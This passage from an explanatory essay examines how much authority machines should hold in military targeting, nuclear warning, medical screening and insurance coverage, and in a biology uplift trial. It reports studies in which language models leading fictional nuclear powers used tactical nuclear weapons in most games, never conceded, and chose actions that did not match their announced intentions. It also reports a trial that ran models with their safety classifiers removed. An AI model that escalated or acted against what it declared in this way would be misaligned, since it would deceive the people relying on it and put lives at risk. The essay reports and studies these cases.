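In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity is much more likely.

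The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into how a Patriot crew came to fire on a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. As the plane began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. With about one minute to decide, they sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired.

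The inquiry found many contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

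The inquiry calls this last problem "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters. The crew, not the computer, decided to launch the missile. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

Commanders then tried to add a check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

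US Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a *Washington Post* report collected in the AI Incident Database. In both accounts, nobody rejected a false classification in time.

The official reviews mostly blamed the arrangements the crews worked under. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the Tornado's attackers had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and its operators as trained to trust the software. It thought this design would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a war in which Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition flew some 41,000 missions. It recommended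 giving operators more control.

Patriot was accurate but still dangerous to its own side because real targets were so rare. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. Its two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights amount to about one in 20,000, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that they made up 18% of its 11 engagements. Crews needed to know how often a missile symbol was wrong, but they had been trained not to ask.

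Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited preparation. Hawley, who had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, later concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

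Human review would probably have saved the Tornado if the reviewer had seen the wider airspace and had more time to decide, but with a real missile there would not have been much more time. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force insisted on authorising every shot. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission.

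A more capable system with the same authority would also have helped. The inquiry concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's destruction, and a radar that rejected interference might have prevented the other loss. Capability therefore mattered more here than in the benefit cases, where no program could have found the missing evidence.

### Lavender

Patriot crews had to decide quickly because a missile might have been heading towards them. The Israeli officers who selected bombing targets in Gaza after October 2023 usually faced no such threat, but some allegedly spent less time on each decision.

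The allegation comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a program that used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the investigation, the program marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

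The sources said that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and that he gave each target about 20 seconds (extract in Longreads, 2024), mainly to confirm that the target was male.

Checking a target's sex could catch a woman listed by mistake, because the armed groups' fighters are men, but it could not catch a civilian man. Lavender's reported error rate was 10%. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants, and the check would have caught few of them.

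The brief checks also made the scale possible. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At one hour per name, the same list would take 37,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 18 officers.

The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The military also denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which analysts had to examine independently. The denial contradicts the sources' account of what the software did, but that account is consistent with people making the key decisions, because an officer can formally approve a strike without any independent reason for it.

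In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an order issued at the start of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, which supports what Abraham's sources said about permissive limits. But the evidence on how long officers spent checking Lavender's output still consists largely of anonymous testimony. Nobody has published records for Lavender comparable to Michigan's computer logs, which showed when MiDAS closed a case, so outsiders can't tell how many officers spent 20 seconds on a check, how long the practice lasted or how often anyone refused a target.

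If the sources are right, the army had in effect delegated to the machine the decision about whether a particular man was a militant, because the reviewer had no other evidence and little reason to reject the machine's answer. Commanders still chose how high a score counted as suspicious, which people were worth attacking and how many bystanders they would accept killing. According to The Conversation, +972 also described a system called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to his family.

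Real human review of the targets would have removed some wrongly identified people from the list and slowed the bombing. A more accurate Lavender would also have misidentified fewer people, but it would not have protected the family of a correctly identified fighter from a strike on their home. The targeting policy caused that harm, and could have caused it with a list compiled by hand, though that list would probably have been much shorter.

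### The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American officers who dealt with false warnings of Soviet nuclear attack had separate evidence, which the Patriot crew and Lavender's reviewers lacked. Mitchell and colleagues date their example of a false warning to 1980 but cite an article about 1979, and the alarms in those two years had different causes.

Declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, document both. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, also documents them.

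On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test data simulating such an attack had entered the live warning computer. Senior officers held an emergency conference and checked the raw data from warning satellites and radars, none of which had detected a launch. They concluded in about six minutes that the warning was false. By then, at least ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not on board.

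The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and then more. Its officers called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared but soon showed new launches, and the displays at different command posts did not match. Bomber crews started their engines and a command aircraft took off from Hawaii before officers ended the alert.

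This time the cause was a failed 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. On 6 June the same fault caused another false alarm, and bomber crews started their engines again.

In his memoirs, former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. with news of a huge attack and was about to call Carter when he heard that it was false. The story is often linked to the 1979 false alarm, which began in mid-morning in Washington. If it happened as Gates told it, it fits the June 1980 alarm better.

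In both years, officers checked whether the sensors agreed with the screens. This stopped the warning from going further, but the first alert measures had begun before the officers knew the answer. Only the president could order a launch, so the officers were not vetoing one that a computer had ordered.

A program could have made the same comparison. Both faults lay between the sensors and the screens, so software that required a matching signal from a satellite or radar would have rejected the false warnings. The cases therefore support requiring independent evidence and limiting authority more clearly than they support relying on human intuition. Some of the remedies were also technical, as NORAD moved its testing to a separate site and changed its messages to make corrupted ones easier to detect.

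A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 gives stronger support to human judgement. Sunlight on clouds triggered a satellite warning of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as false before ground radars could confirm that it was, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He later admitted that he had not been certain. A rule to forward every satellite warning would have sent this one up the chain of command.

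### The dispute over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because a person steers them and chooses their targets.

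The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the moral case for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a machine does not need to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target. It feels no anger or fear, and it need not share people's tendency to read new evidence as confirming what they already expect. Arkin claimed only that future robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, not that existing robots could obey them.

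Past human mistakes give this argument some force. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them. In December 2024 another cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Navy blamed poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" among the crew, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down three American F-15s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, published while the investigation was still open.

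These cases show that people misidentify targets under stress, but not that a machine would do so less often. Patriot failed in the way critics expect, by applying fixed criteria to a situation its designers had not planned for. The laws of war also require an attacker to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no agreed way to score that judgement in a test.

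Another objection is that autonomous weapons could create what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that such a weapon could commit what would otherwise be a war crime and leave nobody who deserved punishment. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander could not predict the particular attack, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

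The usual reply, that a commander who releases a weapon he cannot predict is responsible for releasing it, fits reckless commanders better than careful ones who had good test results. The Patriot shootdowns suggest that the responsibility gap does not require full autonomy. Investigators found no negligence by the crew who fired at the Tornado. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley thought this unfair because the officer had acted as the Army had trained him to. Many people, over more than a decade, had made the choices about training and the automatic mode that Hawley considered decisive.

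Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, because nobody has considered the victim as a person. Egypt took a similar position at the UN in 2023, saying that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Defenders reply that artillery also kills people whom nobody has considered individually, since the gunner often cannot see them. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians, rejecting it on grounds of dignity would also mean more civilian deaths. Better technology cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what matters, not about how well the weapon works.

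A more practical argument is that two countries' weapons could escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than either government could follow, much as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. Exchanges could pause trading and cancel some trades, but no institution can halt both sides of a battle or undo a missile strike. This worry applies most to weapons that are allowed to attack first or pursue a retreating enemy. It applies less to systems that only intercept incoming missiles, for which human approval is also least practical. Hawley himself accepts near-autonomous operation against large salvos that would overwhelm an operator.

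The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Language models in simulated crises

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether AI systems would escalate a conflict if leaders relied on their advice. It gave seven language models 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others, and models tended to suggest more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China or Russia.

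In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose to surrender or give in to its opponent's main demands. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

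The same model looked cautious or aggressive depending on when the game would end, which shows how much the results depend on the game's design. A game also rewards winning, and nobody dies in it. The models may have recognised the games as fiction and written what readers expect from a strategic thriller. Twenty-one games are too few to establish how often a model would escalate, and developers have since released newer models. Most importantly, the models in the games controlled the weapons, an authority that no government is known to have given a language model.

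Comparing models with people is useful, but few studies do it. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions, and the models' aggression changed with their instructions. Such studies can give a government reason not to treat a model as a neutral adviser, but they cannot show whether a president with a model's advice would choose worse than one without it.

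### Current wars and international rules

Weapons that choose their own targets appear to be in use, though not yet widely. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have been deployed in a few instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Many drones in Ukraine are less autonomous. A pilot picks the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. The two kinds can look the same from outside, and Anews notes that public information often does not reveal how much people were involved in a particular attack.

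Countries have discussed rules for such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Instead, the conference gave government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

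Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Ukraine, though at war and heavily reliant on drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

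Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. In October 2026, 163 states there backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The United States, however, has become less supportive. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against a resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States voted against a follow-up, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

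Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2026 India told the UN that it supports the same principle (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). These are political statements, and no treaty enforces them.

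In December 2025 the General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and its opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Three of those four countries had already promised human control over launches. The resolution's wider scope matters because that promise does not cover the machines that supply information for the decision. In 1979 and 1980 those machines produced false information, even though the launch decision was entirely in a person's hands.

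## Cancer screening and insurance decisions about patients

Unlike armies, doctors can test delegation by randomly assigning patients either to a process that includes a machine or to the usual one, and later finding out who was ill. Researchers did this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which was part of Sweden's breast screening programme. American health insurers also use algorithms to help decide how much care to pay for, but there is far less published evidence that these algorithms are right.

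### One radiologist or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two readers find more cancers than one, but many countries are short of radiologists. In the MASAI trial, an AI program called Transpara decided which mammograms still needed two readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023).

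Transpara scored each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, it marked suspicious spots, and radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the image without them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

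Nobody approved Transpara's scores, so they alone determined whether a second radiologist had to read a mammogram. Radiologists made the other decisions. At least one read every mammogram and chose whether to recall the woman, and they could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The first four rows of the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The last two come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

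| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. Interval cancers, which show what screening missed, are those diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out an increase of 20% or more, which was the researchers' aim.

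The rise in sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, needs more careful interpretation. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Randomly chosen groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers, so without AI, most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, but others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need.

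The types of cancer found are fairly encouraging. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

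MASAI's AI group also combined two changes, fewer radiologists per image and a program that marked suspicious spots. An older analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that a second reader detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Removing the second reader would therefore probably have reduced detection, and the program's help more than made up for the loss.

The detailed results suggest what would have happened if Transpara had made more of the decisions. Radiologists recalled 38.9% of the 655 women it flagged as extra high risk, so recalling all of them automatically would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they recalled. The interim analysis also covered 30,464 mammograms with lower scores, from 1 to 7, among which radiologists found six cancers. If nobody had read those mammograms, radiologists would have saved about two thirds of their remaining work and missed at most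 six of the 244 cancers they found.

Human review therefore seems much more valuable for high scores than for low ones. But the radiologists knew the scores, so they may have looked less carefully at mammograms that Transpara scored as low-risk, and six could be an undercount. False alarms did not rise, so Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, though they warn that it could develop as radiologists come to trust the program. Steady false alarms do not rule out the opposite mistake, overlooking a cancer because of a low score, but the interval cancer results are more reassuring about that.

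Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, read all the images at one Swedish unit, using one AI program and one make of X-ray machine. A programme with less experienced staff might not do as well with a single reader.

### Eye tests without a clinician

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye and gives a result without a clinician reading them. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

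The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert graders, who did not see IDx-DR's results, examined better images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with usable results, the program detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who did not. Adjusted for the deliberate recruitment of patients with poorly controlled diabetes, its sensitivity was 87.2%, and it correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the condition. If the program had been wrong about all 40 people whom the experts could not grade, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. At least one author was affiliated with IDx, the program's maker.

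The FDA limited the authorisation to circumstances close to those of the trial. According to the agency's summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, clinics may use the program only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. They must refer anyone it flags to an eye specialist, and retest or refer anyone for whom it gives no result. The program does not check for glaucoma or other eye diseases. The maker may have to notify the FDA again before releasing a major change to the software.

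IDx-DR therefore decides who needs a specialist, but it does not choose a treatment. A specialist can correct a false alarm, but nobody checks a clear result until the next test. In the trial, 25 people with the condition got a clear result, although the program caught 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy the experts judged sight-threatening from the photographs. Many patients would otherwise have no test at all, since fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should.

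*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the manufacturer accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, and calls this exceptional. The clinicians therefore avoid the position of Uber's operator in Tempe, who took the legal blame for a system others had designed. The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access* (2026) adds that better screening is not enough by itself, because patients the program flags still have to get to a specialist.

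In field studies of similar programs, results vary with the product and the place. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) examined images from 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The algorithm could not grade 20.9% of them for retinopathy, while human graders could not grade 13.1%. Clinics have to repeat tests that can't be graded or send the patients to a specialist.

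*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a program with the opposite fault, which was that it accepted too many poor images. At a health centre in Moga, India, human graders considered the images of 50 eyes too poor to read, but the program rejected only four. It also detected swelling at the centre of the retina in only about nine of 34 affected eyes (a sensitivity of 26.5%). It was better at detecting retinopathy that needed a referral, with a sensitivity of 78.9%.

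*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of such programs in clinical use, found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable in several studies. In one study, the AI marked 41% of images for referral, compared with 24% under manual diagnosis. In another, a program trained on images from a Chinese population gave more false alarms for Aboriginal Australians than for other Australians. These programs had much the same task but were not equally good at it, which is a reason to authorise each one for use with a particular camera and group of patients.

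### When the machine is absent

Trials usually measure how people perform while they are using AI. Doctors may also lose skill by relying on it, which does harm only when they have to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

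AI assistance improves adenoma detection while it is in use. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the share with at least one detected adenoma was 54.8% with AI assistance and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the shares were 29.1% and 20.3%.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their four Polish centres began using it for some colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards. If the fall came entirely from lost skill, about one in 17 of these later patients had an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

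The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it, so something other than AI may explain the result. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may find less. Even with AI, the detection rate in that period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved earlier without it. This suggests that the patients or working conditions differed, though it could also mean that the doctors had become less attentive in general. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs confirmation, because it comes from a single before-and-after study.

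If the effect is real, requiring human approval would not prevent it, because doctors already made every decision. A more accurate program would help while it was running but might encourage more reliance. Bainbridge proposed that industrial operators regularly practice without the machine. This seems more promising, although patients examined during practice would lose the program's help.

### nH Predict and the end of coverage

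About half of the Americans in Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, belong to private Medicare Advantage plans. The government pays these plans a set amount for each member, so an insurer keeps more money if it pays for less care.

naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It compared each patient with a database of about six million earlier patients. In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported, from internal documents and former employees, that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

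In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. According to their complaint, the insurer stopped paying for 91-year-old Gene Lokken's rehabilitation from a broken leg and ankle after 19 days, and his family paid about $150,000 for his care over the following year. The complaint alleges that the nH Predict algorithm overrides doctors' judgement and has an error rate of 90%.

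A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance business refused 22.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. The company automated more of its reviews over that period, but the increase does not show that nH Predict caused the refusals or that they were wrong. Since January 2024, Medicare has required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. It clarified in February 2024 guidance that insurers cannot end payment based on a predicted length of stay alone.

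In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the families continue with their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, since the company's documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. He did not decide how UnitedHealth had used nH Predict or how often the program was wrong.

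According to the complaint, 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but only about 0.2% of members appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong.

The share of appealed denials that are reversed can overstate the error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and because an appeal often brings in medical records that the first reviewer never had. The number of successful appeals understates the number of mistakes, because some patients never appeal a wrong denial. Someone recovering from a stroke may be too ill to object, and a family may pay the bill or take the patient home instead.

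Across Medicare Advantage as a whole, these measures can differ widely. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people appealed 11.7% of refusals of advance approval in 2023 and that insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. This means that about 9.6% of all refusals were at least partly reversed on appeal. The health department's inspector general had earlier checked a random sample of refusals from June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. The years and methods differ, but that 13% is much closer to the 9.6% of all refusals reversed than to the 81.7% of appealed refusals reversed.

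A high reversal rate can also signal widespread error. In Michigan, judges rejected most of the fraud findings they saw, and the state later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Only a check of refusals that patients did not appeal could show whether the same is true of nH Predict.

Even a very accurate prediction could do harm if an insurer treated it as a limit. If a program correctly predicts that the typical patient with a certain injury needs 20 days of rehabilitation, stopping payment after 20 days would cut off nearly half of such patients too early. This resembles Robodebt's use of average income. A more capable program could account better for individual differences, but it would still learn from how long past patients stayed, which may not be how long they needed to stay.

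If the families' account is right, human reviewers who read the patients' records and were free to ignore the prediction would probably have prevented most of the wrongful refusals. Staff with a target of staying within 1% of the prediction would have had little freedom to ignore it.

### Why delegation went differently

The screening programs and nH Predict all had narrow tasks, so narrowness alone cannot explain the difference between them. Narrowness helped in screening because researchers could check the answers. A biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer, and expert graders can examine the same eye. It is harder to establish how many days of rehabilitation a patient needed, because someone who goes home early may recover slowly for other reasons.

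Researchers also measured the screening programs before clinics relied on them. IDx-DR had to beat accuracy targets that its maker had discussed with the FDA, and MASAI's organisers could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Medicine does not always require such tests before hospitals use a program. Sánchez cites a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. The program scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

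Screening programmes and insurers also learn about their mistakes in different ways. Sweden's cancer registry records cancers that screening missed, whether or not the women complain. A wrongful refusal of coverage saves an insurer money, and the insurer may never hear of the mistake unless the patient appeals.

Financial interest is only part of the explanation. IDx sells its program, and Sweden's screening service wanted to save radiologists' time, so both had reasons to favour automation. But both had agreed in advance which results would count as failure, and both published what they found. UnitedHealth could do something similar by having independent doctors review a random sample of its refusals, including those that patients never appealed.

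## Biological weapons and companion chatbots, where the machine decides nothing

In the Swedish screening trial, a program's score determined whether a second radiologist looked at an X-ray. A language model that answers questions about biology makes no such decision, because the person who asked decides whether to believe the answer and what to do with it. If such a model helps someone make a weapon, the cause is not that the machine had too much authority. Lawsuits over teenagers' use of companion chatbots also concern machines that could only talk, though it is less clear that the teenagers' decisions were entirely their own.

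### The uplift argument

Very few people want to start an epidemic, and most of those who do would not know how to make the pathogen. A model that explains procedures, suggests why an experiment failed and answers follow-up questions might supply some of the missing skill. The added risk depends on how much more the model helps than search engines and textbooks, which already contain a great deal of information.

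Suppose 100 people each try to build a biological weapon, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. If AI help makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, this rises to about 13%. If it also leads twice as many people to try, it rises to about 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest uplift could matter when one success might kill a great many people. If amateurs have practically no chance to begin with, though, multiplying that chance by 1.4 changes very little.

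Sceptics think amateurs would fail in the laboratory, whatever they had read. Much of what biologists know is tacit, such as how to recognise healthy cells and keep them free of contamination. An attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment, and find time to work, without attracting attention. A model could therefore do very well in a written virology test without making its user any better at the practical work.

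### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce is not known to cause disease.

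The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

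Four people with a model (5.2%) and five without one (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. But the models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked across the tasks.

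Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a reduction in success, but it makes an uplift of more than 2.6 times unlikely. The pooled estimate for the whole sequence was only about 1.3 times, although gains of 1.4 times on each of three tasks would give 2.7 times if they multiplied. This is perhaps because the same able people tended to succeed at every task.

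The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on completing the sequence. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

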